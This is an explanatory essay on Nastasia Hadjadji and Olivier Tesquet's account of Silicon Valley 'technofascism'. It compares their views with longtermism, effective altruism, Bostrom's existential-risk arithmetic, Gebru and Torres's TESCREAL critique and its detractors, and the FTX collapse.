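# Nastasia Hadjadji's critique of longtermism, effective altruism and the TESCREAL bundle

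## Hadjadji, her book and the ideas it criticises

Nastasia Hadjadji is a French journalist and columnist who specialises in the political economy of digital technology. With Olivier Tesquet, who covers technology's effects on society for the investigations unit of the magazine Télérama, she wrote *Apocalypse Nerds. Comment les technofascistes ont pris le pouvoir* ("How the technofascists took power"), which Éditions Divergences published in September 2025. They argue that a set of entrepreneurs, financiers and ideologues around Donald Trump's second administration wants to hollow out democratic states and make private forms of sovereignty compete with them. They call this technofascism, which Tesquet defines in a joint interview, *L'avenir du technofascisme* (Hadjadji and Tesquet, 2026), as the meeting of an authoritarian libertarianism with a fascistic exercise of power. The ideologies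 they consider close to it include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose adherents mostly think of themselves as trying to do good. All three are among the seven related movements that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres call by the acronym TESCREAL.

Hadjadji came to the subject through cryptocurrency. Her first essay, *No Crypto. Comment Bitcoin a envoûté la planète* (Divergences, 2023), attacks the crypto industry and partly traces its origins. According to Haupterl's long review, *Au cœur de l'envoûtement capitaliste*, the book follows the cypherpunks, programmers who wanted encryption to shield private life from the state, as they drifted towards libertarian politics from the late 1980s. Their mailing list, opened in 1992, brought together Julian Assange, later of WikiLeaks, and Marc Andreessen, whose venture fund later financed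 much of the crypto industry. In her last chapter Hadjadji argues that far-right figures such as the investor Peter Thiel like crypto because its founding ideas are reactionary: it assumes general distrust between people and treats central banks as the villain. Haupterl shares much of her hostility to crypto but thinks she gives too little weight to some awkward facts. For instance, the cryptocurrency Ethereum cut its energy use by nearly 100 per cent when it changed how it validates transactions, but Hadjadji doesn't change her verdict on the industry's environmental harm.

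Hadjadji says in the interview with Tesquet that this research showed her a reactionary Silicon Valley much older than the Trump years. The Californian counterculture was relaxed about drugs and morals, but many of the people in it read Ayn Rand and the Austrian economists and wanted the market to run society. *Apocalypse Nerds* extends the genealogy to the people who now hold power. A Montreuil bookshop's notice for a discussion with the authors, Café-Librairie Michèle Firk's *Discussion autour du livre "Apocalypse nerds"* (2025), lists Elon Musk, Thiel, Andreessen, the OpenAI chief Sam Altman, the anti-democratic blogger Curtis Yarvin and Nick Bostrom. Bostrom is an academic philosopher who runs no company and holds no office, so if he belongs on the list, it is because of his ideas.

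### Transhumanism and existential risk

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and death. Hadjadji describes it similarly, as the wish to overcome every cognitive, bodily and earthly limit, but adds that the promise is for an elite. Bostrom helped to organise the movement by founding the World Transhumanist Association with the British philosopher David Pearce in 1998. In 2005 he set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which he directed until it closed in 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced a wide public to the possible dangers of AI that far exceeds human ability.

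His other lasting contribution is the concept of existential risk. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom sorted risks by scope (one person, one group, the whole world) and by whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide that annihilates a people is local and terminal, and thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. He used the term "existential" for risks that are both global and terminal. The usual definition is now a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

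The second half of that definition extends it beyond extinction. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in the journal *Global Policy*, Bostrom (2013) also counted permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. He included cases where humanity reaches maturity in an irremediably flawed form, or reaches it well and is ruined later. Counting stagnation as a catastrophe links existential risk to transhumanism. Under Bostrom's classification, it would be a catastrophe if people lived contentedly for a million years with roughly today's technology, because humanity would not have become what it could have. Many people would call that a decent outcome. People can fear nuclear war or engineered plagues without accepting this classification, and most who fear them have no transhumanist hopes.

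### Effective altruism

Effective altruism began with a focus on poverty. In *Will MacAskill*, a profile on the movement's website, MacAskill dates the beginning to early 2009, when he was a young philosopher unhappy with his career plans and met Toby Ord, who had an idea for an organisation called Giving What We Can. They launched it at the end of that year. Members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they believe most cost-effective. The founders had noticed that projects differ greatly in how much good they do. The same effort might help a hundred times as many people, by the same amount each, in one programme as in another. They went on from donations to careers, with the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, and to the question of which problems deserve attention.

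The name "effective altruism" dates from 3 December 2011, when seventeen people, including Ord and MacAskill, chose it for the Centre for Effective Altruism. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) defined it precisely as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and then acting on the answer. He takes "the good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally, but only as a first approximation.

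MacAskill insists that this definition describes a project and imposes no duty on anyone. It does not specify how much people should give, and someone who believes that rights limit what one may do for the greater good can take part. Of the movement's leaders who answered a 2015 survey, 80 per cent wanted the definition to include no obligation to sacrifice. Members seem to have felt more obliged. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 self-selected members, 56.5 per cent called effective altruism a moral duty or obligation and 37.7 per cent called it an opportunity.

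According to MacAskill, in 2016 effective altruism protected 6.5 million children from malaria with bednets, spared 360 million hens from cages, and helped make technical AI safety a mainstream field of machine-learning research. Ten years later, AI accounts for much of the movement's influence. Puel (2026), in *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?*, recalls that the movement once made Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto entrepreneur convicted of fraud, appear virtuous, but devotes more space to its ties with the AI company Anthropic, which by one estimate could direct up to 156 billion dollars to philanthropy after its stock market listing. In October 2026 *The Economist* put effective altruism on its cover, called it the most important idea of the century, and gave MacAskill a right of reply. A journalist of political economy could therefore take an interest in the movement without being interested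 in moral philosophy.

### Longtermism

Effective altruism moved from bednets to AI largely through longtermism, a view that developed within the movement. In *'Longtermism'*, a post on the movement's online forum, MacAskill (2019) recalls that until 2017 the view's adherents went by clumsy phrases such as "people interested in x-risk reduction". He proposed the new word in October 2017. His argument for the view is easiest to follow in *The Case for Longtermism*, an essay for the *New York Times*, where it has three premises.

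Longtermists hold that future people count morally. Suppose a hiker leaves a broken glass bottle on a path, and a child later cuts herself on the shards. MacAskill says it makes no moral difference whether she does so in a week or in a century. Most readers will accept this premise, but it is stronger than it looks because it rules out a standard assumption in economics. Economists typically discount the wellbeing of later people by something like 1.5 per cent a year merely for being later, while longtermists set this discount at zero. At 1.5 per cent, a person living a thousand years from now counts for about one three-millionth of a person today, so the far future has almost no weight in any calculation.

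There could be very many future people. MacAskill asks the reader to imagine living every human life in turn, from the first *Homo sapiens* onwards. If humanity lasts about a million years, as long as a typical mammal species, 99.5 per cent of that combined life is still to come, even if the population falls to a tenth of today's.

The argument also holds that people today can affect how those lives go. MacAskill himself doubted this step longest, and it is the one that depends on facts about the world. Greenhouse gases are a clear example, since some of their effects last for hundreds of thousands of years. He worries more about nuclear war, engineered viruses and above all advanced AI, which might allow a dictatorship to entrench itself permanently or might slip out of human control. He cites Ord's estimate, from *The Precipice*, of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within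 the next century. In response, he recommends fairly ordinary measures: monitoring wastewater for new viruses, better protective equipment, and research on how AI systems work inside. He denies that any of this requires sacrificing the present, and points out that cleaner energy and fewer pandemics would also help people alive today.

The definition of longtermism that MacAskill settled on in 2021 makes "positively influencing the longterm future" *a* key moral priority of our time, while strong longtermism makes it *the* key priority. How much follows from the three premises depends on which version one accepts. Someone who accepts the first can put a share of public money into pandemic prevention and leave the rest of the budget alone, but accepting the second would reorder all their priorities. MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves worked out a more exact version of strong longtermism,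 which holds that in a wide class of decisions, the best option is one of the few whose expected effects on the very long run are best. By the very long run, MacAskill means roughly everything after the next thousand years. This suggests ranking the options by their effects beyond that point, keeping the top few, and using nearer effects only to choose among them.

MacAskill's original 2017 definition of longtermism was the strong one. In 2019 he gave two reasons for using "longtermism", without a qualifier, for the weaker claim. Most people would find the weaker claim attractive, whereas even defenders of the strong one find it unintuitive, and if the public accepted the weaker claim and acted on it, that would achieve most of what longtermists want. He also observed that environmentalism and feminism never involved the claim that their cause was always the most important thing. The doctrines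 he could think of that did were totalitarian Marxism and fascism, which he did not want to imitate.

MacAskill explained the difference between mild and strong longtermism on a public forum, though a suspicious reader would have some grounds for seeing it as marketing, with the mild version for the public and the strong one for academics. When asked on the 80,000 Hours podcast why the long term should not be the overwhelming priority, he replied that longtermism comes in several strengths. He was blunter in the discussion under his 2019 post. He thought strong longtermism was correct for anyone who accepts the basic view and also assumes that one should maximise expected value impartially and that the future is big and open to influence.

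### Bostrom's arithmetic

The best-known calculation in this literature, from Bostrom's 2013 article, shows how much those added assumptions can affect the result. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and sustains a billion people at a time, each living for a century, there will be ten million centuries with a billion lives in each, or 10¹⁶ lives. Bostrom treats this figure as conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers.

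Now suppose that some action lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻², and a millionth of that is 10⁻⁸, or one chance in a hundred million. Multiply the chance by what is at stake:

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

According to Bostrom, the action has an expected value of at least a hundred million human lives.

The argument appeals to supporters because its conclusion holds even if the estimate of future lives is far too high. If that estimate is cut by a factor of a thousand, this barely perceptible reduction in risk is still worth 100,000 lives. Few people work on such risks, so a little extra effort might plausibly reduce them by that much. The calculation also shows how completely ordinary thinking leaves out future people. If we count only the roughly eight billion people now alive, the same reduction is worth 80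 lives. The difference between 80 and a hundred million comes entirely from people who do not exist yet, and anyone who agreed about the glass bottle has already accepted that they matter.

The same feature alarms critics. If the sum is a guide to action, a donor who could save a million people for certain should instead fund a project with a one in a hundred million chance of averting extinction. Nobody can measure a probability that small, or check afterwards whether the project changed it, so the decision depends heavily on who gets to assert the number. An AI company's founder, for example, could assert it about their own company. In *Save the Children’s Children*, his review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, Baggini argues that the view seems to make present wars and the pandemic "mere details of history".

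Part of this alarm is about a premise separate from the calculation. The calculation ranks outcomes, but the conclusion that people must, or may, do whatever brings about the top-ranked one requires a further claim. MacAskill rejects any duty to maximise the good where that would violate someone's rights, and he allows parents to favour their own children. But these limits are not part of the calculation, so a reader who takes only the calculation from Bostrom will miss them.

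In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad starts from this passage and argues that estimates of this kind are inflated. His first objection is that Bostrom's figure concerns cumulative risk, the total across the whole billion years, while an action taken today mostly changes the risk in this century. Getting through this century is worth 10¹⁶ lives only if humanity also gets through nearly all of the ten million centuries that follow. If the risk stays at Ord's one in six per century, a humanity that survives this century can expect about five more. At a billion lives each, that comes to five billion lives, and Bostrom's tiny reduction is worth about 50 lives instead of a hundred million. For anything close to the full figure, the risk per century has to drop well below one in ten million and stay there. Ord does expect it to drop, because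 he regards the present as an unusually dangerous period that humanity can leave behind for good, and if he is right, most of Bostrom's figure is restored.

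## How Gebru and Torres grouped seven movements as TESCREAL

Thorstad evaluates longtermism as an argument and checks its numbers, while Gebru and Torres study its history by looking at who developed it, who funded it and what else those people believed. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which publishes criticism of the AI industry. In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres, a defector from the movement, recalls being an active member from 2009 to 2019 and one of the most prolific writers on existential risk.

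In late 2022 Gebru began working with Torres on the ideas behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to match people across most intellectual tasks. According to Torres, in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, words like "singularitarianism" made their drafts practically unreadable, so Torres coined one word for the whole cluster. In the first half of 2023 Gebru used it on social media, and Andreessen for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. That June, Torres explained the acronym to general readers in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023). *The TESCREAL bundle*, which makes the full argument, appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024.

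The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, roughly in the order they appeared. Globaia's guide to the paper describes extropianism as the first organised transhumanist movement, which Max More and Tom Morrow launched with their Extropy Institute in 1988. Extropians expected intelligence and lifespans to grow without limit, and trusted free markets more than governments to achieve this. Singularitarians believe that self-improving AI will soon advance beyond human understanding, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects to happen in 2045. In the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's modern version of cosmism, people will merge with machines, spread to the stars and eventually engineer space-time. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, calls cosmism a near-synonym for extropianism. Rationalism here means the community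 around LessWrong, a blog that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to improve people's reasoning, and has little to do with Descartes. Many members decided that working on AI was the best use of a well-trained mind.

### The people, the money and the promise

The most concrete evidence for treating these movements together is that the same people were involved in several of them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active extropians in the 1990s. Yudkowsky later founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and hired Goertzel there. Goertzel popularised the term AGI, which he got from a former employee, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, a conference that helped DeepMind get its initial funding from Thiel. In Oxford, Bostrom's institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective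 Altruism. The movements' funders overlap less. Globaia lists Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as major backers of the rationalists, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz as a backer of effective altruism.

All this helps explain how an idea from a small mailing list became the goal of large companies, but it is weaker evidence of what motivates those companies now. In the 2023 Truthdig overview, Torres granted that Microsoft and Google want profit, but called this only part of the explanation. Torres has since claimed that an exhaustive explanation of the race to superintelligence must include all seven ideologies. That may be true, but an exhaustive explanation would also have to include graphics chips and advertising revenue, so the claim doesn't settle how much the ideologies matter.

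Gebru and Torres think the movements also share a promise that AGI will bring utopia. Goertzel wanted a "transhuman AGI" that would be humanity's successor, more than a tool. Kurzweil predicted the end of illness. Longtermism supplied an ethical reason to care about AGI. When Bostrom counts digital minds across the accessible universe, his estimate of future lives rises from 10¹⁶ to 10⁵⁸. Anyone who accepts that estimate has equally enormous reasons to want the technology that would make such minds possible and to fear getting it wrong. Gebru and Torres compare this pairing of utopia and apocalypse to Christianity's. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, adopts their account and adds that fear of the apocalypse drives believers to build AGI first.

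Gebru and Torres object most strongly to what this pursuit does to people alive now. They quote Bostrom's remark that a "giant massacre for man" might be only a "small misstep for mankind", a particularly callous form of his old distinction between endurable and terminal disasters. They also cite PELTIV ("Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value"), a metric that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested for scoring people. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, people working on AI scored highest, people working on poverty or climate scored low, and an IQ of 100 lowered a candidate's score. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) records a related complaint among AI ethics researchers, that elites worry about extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them in any other way. In November 2026, Gebru also told the journalist Gil Duran, in *The real danger of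 AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), that AI data centres do great environmental damage and aren't really necessary.

One argument in the paper does not depend on the history of these movements. Engineers can use standard methods to test a system with a specific application. But nobody has defined what AGI is supposed to do, so, according to the abstract on the Center for Genetics and Society's site, nobody can appropriately test whether it is safe. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

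### The eugenics genealogy

Eugenics is the attempt to improve the human stock by influencing who is born and with what traits. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper, the first eugenicists encouraged people with traits they liked to have children and stopped those they considered unfit from doing so. Gebru and Torres date a second wave to the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to change people within one generation, and they consider the TESCREAL movements examples of it. The biologist Julian Huxley links the two waves, since he popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

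Huxley's career is weak evidence by itself. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", and his follower Karl Pearson also founded much of modern statistics, but nobody treats computing a correlation as a sign of eugenic beliefs. Gebru and Torres's argument requires that the old attitudes were passed down with the ideas, and they claim this happened. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, racism, classism, ableism and similar attitudes "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". Testing that claim requires evidence about recent people.

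The best-known item is an email that Bostrom sent to the extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old graduate student. *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* (Torres 2023) describes how Torres found it in 2022. In the email, Bostrom asserted that black people are less intelligent than white people, and spelled out a racial slur while describing how others would hear the claim. He published an apology in January 2023, shortly before Torres's article appeared. He repudiated the email, called it disgusting, and rejected eugenics in the ordinary sense of the word. But on whether genes contribute to differences between groups, he said only that he had no expertise and left the question to others, which many critics took as an evasion. Bostrom later reported that an Oxford investigation had judged the apology sincere and had not found him to be a racist.

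The email is damning about Bostrom in 1996, but it bears on the wider movement mainly because he sent it to the extropians' mailing list. Gebru and Torres cite other messages from that year in which leading extropians ranked races by intelligence, while some members worried that the press would call them neo-Nazis. These messages are fair evidence about the culture of one mailing list thirty years ago, but they reveal little about a student who took the Giving What We Can pledge in 2015.

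Gebru and Torres also point to Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, which lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will outbreed the others. A eugenicist of 1910 would have recognised this worry, but Bostrom gave it almost no weight. He noted in the same passage that measured IQ had been rising, and that genetic evolution is so slow that other developments would make the matter moot.

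This argument relies heavily on the word "eugenics". Torres calls transhumanism "eugenics on steroids", because transhumanists want to leave the human species behind, whereas the old eugenicists wanted to perfect it. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, takes Thiel as an example. When an interviewer asked Thiel whether the human race should survive, he hesitated at length before he said yes, then explained that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. That wish is radical, but slowing an adult's ageing does not influence who is born, so by the usual definition it isn't eugenics. Selecting embryos for intelligence is eugenics, even when parents choose it without state coercion. Cockerell (2026), in *A hotbed of eugenics*, offers current material for this narrower comparison, connecting Stanford's past as a centre of scientific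 racism with talk in today's Silicon Valley of "human betterment" and breeding super babies.

### Whether common ancestry shows common belief

Brennan grants that the concept is useful up to a point. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds aren't special, that AI will greatly shape the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. Outsiders do need those shared premises explained, but Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist, for example, can worry about advanced AI and reject transhumanism altogether.

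According to Brennan, Torres also mistakes philosophers' thought experiments for plans. Yudkowsky has argued that it would be better to torture one person than to let an unimaginable number of people get dust specks in their eyes, but nobody will ever face that choice. In practice, 80,000 Hours has consistently advised against harmful jobs, and large funders such as Open Philanthropy divide their money between present and future people. Brennan concludes that the real dispute is factual. Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan thinks that if longtermists considered climate change the largest extinction risk, they would be seriously discussing a temporary ban on aeroplanes. They believe AI is more dangerous, so they don't campaign for one.

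Brennan goes too far in saying that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Suppose two people agree that climate change will kill many millions and has a one in a thousand chance of ending humanity. One ranks threats by their effect on the next billion years, and so cares almost entirely about the risk of extinction. The other cares mostly about the millions of deaths. They would disagree about where the money should go even though they agree on the facts.

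Eli Sennesh and James Hughes go further than Brennan in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They call the idea a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. "Conspiracy theory" seems wrong, since Gebru and Torres allege no secret plan and work largely from published books and mailing lists. The point about incompatible tenets is stronger. Extropians wanted free individuals and markets to steer technology, but Yudkowsky, once an active extropian, now supports an international treaty against AI development that could be enforced with military strikes. Hughes himself fits the bundle poorly, because he is a left-wing transhumanist and Torres places a libertarian transhumanism at its core.

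### Torres's replies

Torres answers that Sennesh and Hughes wrote before Gebru and Torres had published anything on the subject, and relied on a handful of social media posts. That might explain a misunderstanding, but it doesn't resolve the incompatibilities between the movements' tenets. Torres's more substantial reply is that nobody said the seven movements were identical. Torres compares them to places on a wall map of ideologies, six feet by four. From close up, the seven occupy distinct but overlapping places. From across the room they merge into one spot, more than five feet from Gebru and Torres. Torres attributes the quarrels within the cluster to the narcissism of small differences.

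To show how small the differences are, Torres compares Yudkowsky with Gil Verdon, a leading advocate of accelerationism, the view that AI should advance as fast as possible. Verdon wants superintelligence soon and doesn't mind if it replaces humanity. Yudkowsky wants it too, but only once researchers know how to make it share human values. He has said that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to get godlike minds that care about each other and have fun, "I would ultimately make that trade-off". A reader who finds that future repellent may see little difference between the two men. But their disagreement matters to a legislator proposing a pause on AI research, because they would take opposite sides on the bill even though they imagine similar futures ten thousand years from now.

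Torres also offers a test of membership, which is that a TESCREAList must believe people ought to create a new, posthuman species. This answers part of Brennan's objection because it excludes effective altruists who only buy bednets, and Torres accepts that some effective altruists don't count. But Gebru has used the word in a way that doesn't fit this test. In May 2023 People of Color in Tech (2023) quoted her as saying that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle, because he had written about rogue AI and prominently cited people like Bostrom. Someone can cite Bostrom on a danger without believing that people ought to create a posthuman species. Torres acknowledges that Gebru may interpret the term differently, but her usage still applies the label to people because of their associations, which is what Brennan objects to.

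Torres widened the term again in a social media post of 15 September 2026, defining TESCREAL as "just a name for the Silicon Valley worldview". Torres holds that nearly everyone in the Valley is a transhumanist, but cites no survey. One reader of the article for sceptics guessed that fewer than a fifth of tech employees are, also without data. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) then applied the genealogy to AI safety. Torres argues from definitions: an existential catastrophe is anything that prevents a posthuman utopia, and "alignment" means avoiding such a catastrophe, so an aligned AI is one that brings the utopia about. This describes some of the field's founders reasonably well, and Torres limits the claim to AI safety "as traditionally conceived". Someone can test whether a chatbot deceives its users without holding any views on space colonisation.

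Torres's case against effective altruism that month relied instead on evidence about conduct and money. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) recounts that MacAskill persuaded Bankman-Fried to get rich in order to give, and that the umbrella organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism bought an Oxfordshire manor for 18.5 million dollars. Torres also cites a whistleblower's claim that MacAskill had a budget of ten million dollars to promote *What We Owe the Future*. The seriousness of these charges does not depend on anything Julian Huxley wrote.

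### The critique in French

The journalist Thibault Prévost helped to bring this critique to French readers with *Les prophètes de l'IA. Pourquoi la Silicon Valley nous vend l'apocalypse* (Lux, 2024), published about a year before *Apocalypse Nerds*. The subtitle, "Why Silicon Valley is selling us the apocalypse", presents the apocalypse as a sales pitch, which the sellers may or may not believe. Torres, by contrast, thinks the founders and true believers at the AI companies sincerely want to create posthumans. Duran raises a suspicion similar to Prévost's when he introduces Gebru, asking whether the apocalyptic storyline is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. Both could be true of the same company, or even of the same person, but a study of the belief would start with Bostrom and Kurzweil, while a study of the sales pitch would learn more from the companies'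 accounts and contracts.

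## What Hadjadji and Tesquet say about longtermism, effective altruism and transhumanism

In January 2026 Jean-Louis Missika and Henri Verdier interviewed Hadjadji and Tesquet at length about their book for the online review *La Grande Conversation*. This account of their views relies on that interview, not on the book. In the interview, Hadjadji and Tesquet bring up transhumanism several times, but neither mentions longtermism, effective altruism or the acronym TESCREAL. They also don't name Gebru, Torres, Bostrom, MacAskill or Bankman-Fried.

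This doesn't prove that the book ignores them. Café-Librairie Michèle Firk, the bookshop that put Bostrom on its list, advertised an evening about Silicon Valley's ideological oddities and their racist, eugenicist and authoritarian results. Other hosts left the philosophers out. The podcast Trench Tech (2025) announced a discussion of Trump's second term and the "accelerationism of the elites". A Swiss event notice, AUBP's *How technofascists took power* (2025), named Musk, Thiel, Yarvin and Vice President J.D. Vance. Ugo Palheta, who hosted Hadjadji and Tesquet for Spectre's *Le techno-fascisme, stade suprême du capitalisme ?*, introduced the technofascists as an ideological constellation and a fraction of the bourgeoisie. These are the hosts' words, so they only roughly indicate what Hadjadji and Tesquet stress. But on this evidence, the statement that longtermism descends from eugenics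 is Torres's, and quoting it as Hadjadji's misattributes it.

### Transhumanism as a refusal of limits

Hadjadji describes the technology bosses at the head of Trump's coalition as people who believe in transcendence through machines. She says they combine transhumanism with libertarianism or with paleolibertarianism, which she defines as free-market economics with social conservatism. They hope to upload their brains to computers, settle other planets and avoid dying. She thinks they are revolted that the body and the Earth will one day end. When Verdier said this future was for a hundred thousand people, she agreed that it was for an elite and called it deeply aristocratic. She compares the outlook to French society before the Revolution, arguing that people so much richer than everyone else need a divine justification, and that their wealth becomes a sign that they are among the elect.

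Hadjadji's phrase "for an elite" is unfair to many transhumanists as a description of their doctrine. Bostrom argued in a 2005 essay that everyone should have access to enhancement, and Hughes wants governments to guarantee it. Hadjadji's claim may still be right as a forecast, because a treatment for ageing could stay expensive for decades, and its price would depend more on patents and health insurance than on Bostrom's hopes. She doesn't discuss costs in the interview, so her case depends on the kind of people who promote the idea.

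Tesquet compares transhumanism with fascism. He uses the historian Roger Griffin's term "palingenesis" for the belief that a nation or political body can be reborn by purifying itself. Tesquet finds this logic in some transhumanist discourse and in the most reactionary part of the religious right, though he grants that their doctrines plainly differ. The comparison uses only half of Griffin's idea, because Griffin's fascists want the rebirth of a nation, and someone who hopes to live to 300 need not care about any nation. A promise of rebirth is not enough to make a movement fascist, since baptism and communist revolution promise one too. Hadjadji finds the theme of regeneration in Trump's promise to restore America, which fits Griffin's idea better because it concerns a nation.

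Tesquet also explains why the two kinds of rebirth conflict. Attendees at the National Conservatism Conference, a gathering of the American nationalist right, received technofascism coolly because salvation through AI competes with salvation through God. He thinks the two camps can form a tactical alliance without resolving this conflict.

Tesquet argues that the American obsession with birth rates has some of its roots in Europe, and cites the French billionaire Pierre-Édouard Stérin, who has called for many more births "of European stock". Silicon Valley, he says, has given this logic a technical form, with children made to order and optimised family lines. This is eugenics by the usual definition, so Tesquet avoids the problem Torres creates by applying the word to people who want to slow their own ageing. He has less evidence that the idea came partly from Europe. He notes that when Yarvin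 visits Paris, he meets only the far-right politician Éric Zemmour and Renaud Camus, who formulated the "great replacement" theory. This is decent evidence that the theory crossed the Atlantic, but it doesn't connect Stérin to anyone who screens embryos in California.

Hadjadji says technofascists find democracy too slow, and even call it a "dysgenic" form that belongs to the past. Bostrom's "dysgenic pressures" were about who has children, whereas Hadjadji is describing contempt for a political system. She also calls the technofascists' attitude utilitarian, meaning that they look for efficiency. Effective altruists look for efficiency too, and many are sympathetic to utilitarianism, the moral theory that the best action is the one that produces the most wellbeing. But MacAskill counts everyone's wellbeing equally, and the people Hadjadji has in mind want to keep the state's police and army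 but get rid of its welfare system.

### How their account differs from Gebru and Torres's

In both accounts, a small group promises a future without death or earthly limits, the promise resembles a religion, and other people pay for the data centres. This overlap is not evidence of borrowing. Hadjadji credits Sylvie Laurent's *La Contre-révolution californienne* (2025) as her source on the links between Silicon Valley, eugenicists and believers in racial hierarchy. French audiences had also encountered the three movements as a group before *Apocalypse Nerds* appeared. The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia gave a lecture on them in Paris in April 2024. ICP's notice for the lecture, *Longtermisme, altruisme efficace et transhumanisme* (2024), presented all three as ideologies of technology billionaires and used no acronym for them.

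The accounts differ most on what holds the group together. Gebru and Torres describe a family of movements with common ancestors and a common goal. Tesquet thinks looking for a shared doctrine is a left-wing reflex. His example is the list of inspirations in Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which he calls a collage. It includes an Italian futurist, Ayn Rand, the economist Friedrich Hayek, the computing pioneer Ada Lovelace and Andy Warhol. In his view, the factions around Trump sometimes have radically different visions of the world, and for now a common enemy is enough to keep them together.

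Neither author discusses the objections to the acronym, but they had little reason to, since they don't use it. Sennesh and Hughes's complaint that TESCREAL lumps together incompatible philosophies doesn't apply to Tesquet's account, because he takes the incompatibility for granted. But his account also makes it harder to argue guilt by association. If Thiel and a Baptist nationalist can be allies while disagreeing about God, an effective altruist who once took Thiel's money may disagree with him about nearly everything.

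The interview also leaves out most of what Gebru and Torres say about AGI, including superintelligence as humanity's successor, digital people, and whether engineers can test a system that has no defined purpose. Hadjadji talks about AI mainly as an industry that a handful of companies own. Verdier mentions people who think humanity's goal is to consume all the energy in the universe, an idea close to what Torres means by cosmism, and says they will come back to it, but they never do.

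Tesquet comes closest to longtermist reasoning when he describes venture capital. He says investors back a hundred ideas, knowing that 99 will fail and that one might make a fortune and, "who knows", save humanity. He calls this an asymmetric bet with something religious about it. Bostrom similarly multiplies a tiny chance by an enormous payoff. But an investor usually learns within a decade or two which idea succeeded, while a donor who pays for a one in a hundred million reduction in the risk of extinction never learns whether it worked.

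### The Bankman-Fried case

Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, did treat his life as a bet of this kind, and he made his money in cryptocurrency, the industry Hadjadji attacked in *No Crypto*. He was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he had lunch with MacAskill in 2012. Táíwò and Stein recount in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?* that MacAskill pitched him "earning to give", which means making as much money as possible to donate more. In *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion*, McBain (2023) tells the story of a gifted student who asked how to do the most good and was told to consider banking. A doctor in a poor country helps the patients she treats, but a banker who gives away half his salary can pay for several doctors. If he turns the job down, whoever takes it will probably give much less.

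Bankman-Fried went to work for a trading firm. In 2017 he founded a crypto trading company, Alameda Research, and in 2019 the exchange FTX, where customers could deposit money and trade. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with MacAskill as an adviser. It made grants to improve humanity's long-term prospects and planned to give away at least 100 million dollars that year.

In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but FTX could not pay them because Alameda had used about eight billion dollars of their money. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Effective Ventures, the umbrella organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, repaid nearly 27 million dollars to FTX's bankruptcy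 estate.

Bankman-Fried's politics don't match the alliance that Hadjadji describes. She says that hundreds of millions of dollars from the technology industry, much of it from crypto, were decisive in re-electing Trump. Bankman-Fried was one of the Democrats' largest known donors in 2022, although he later said he had secretly given about as much to Republicans.

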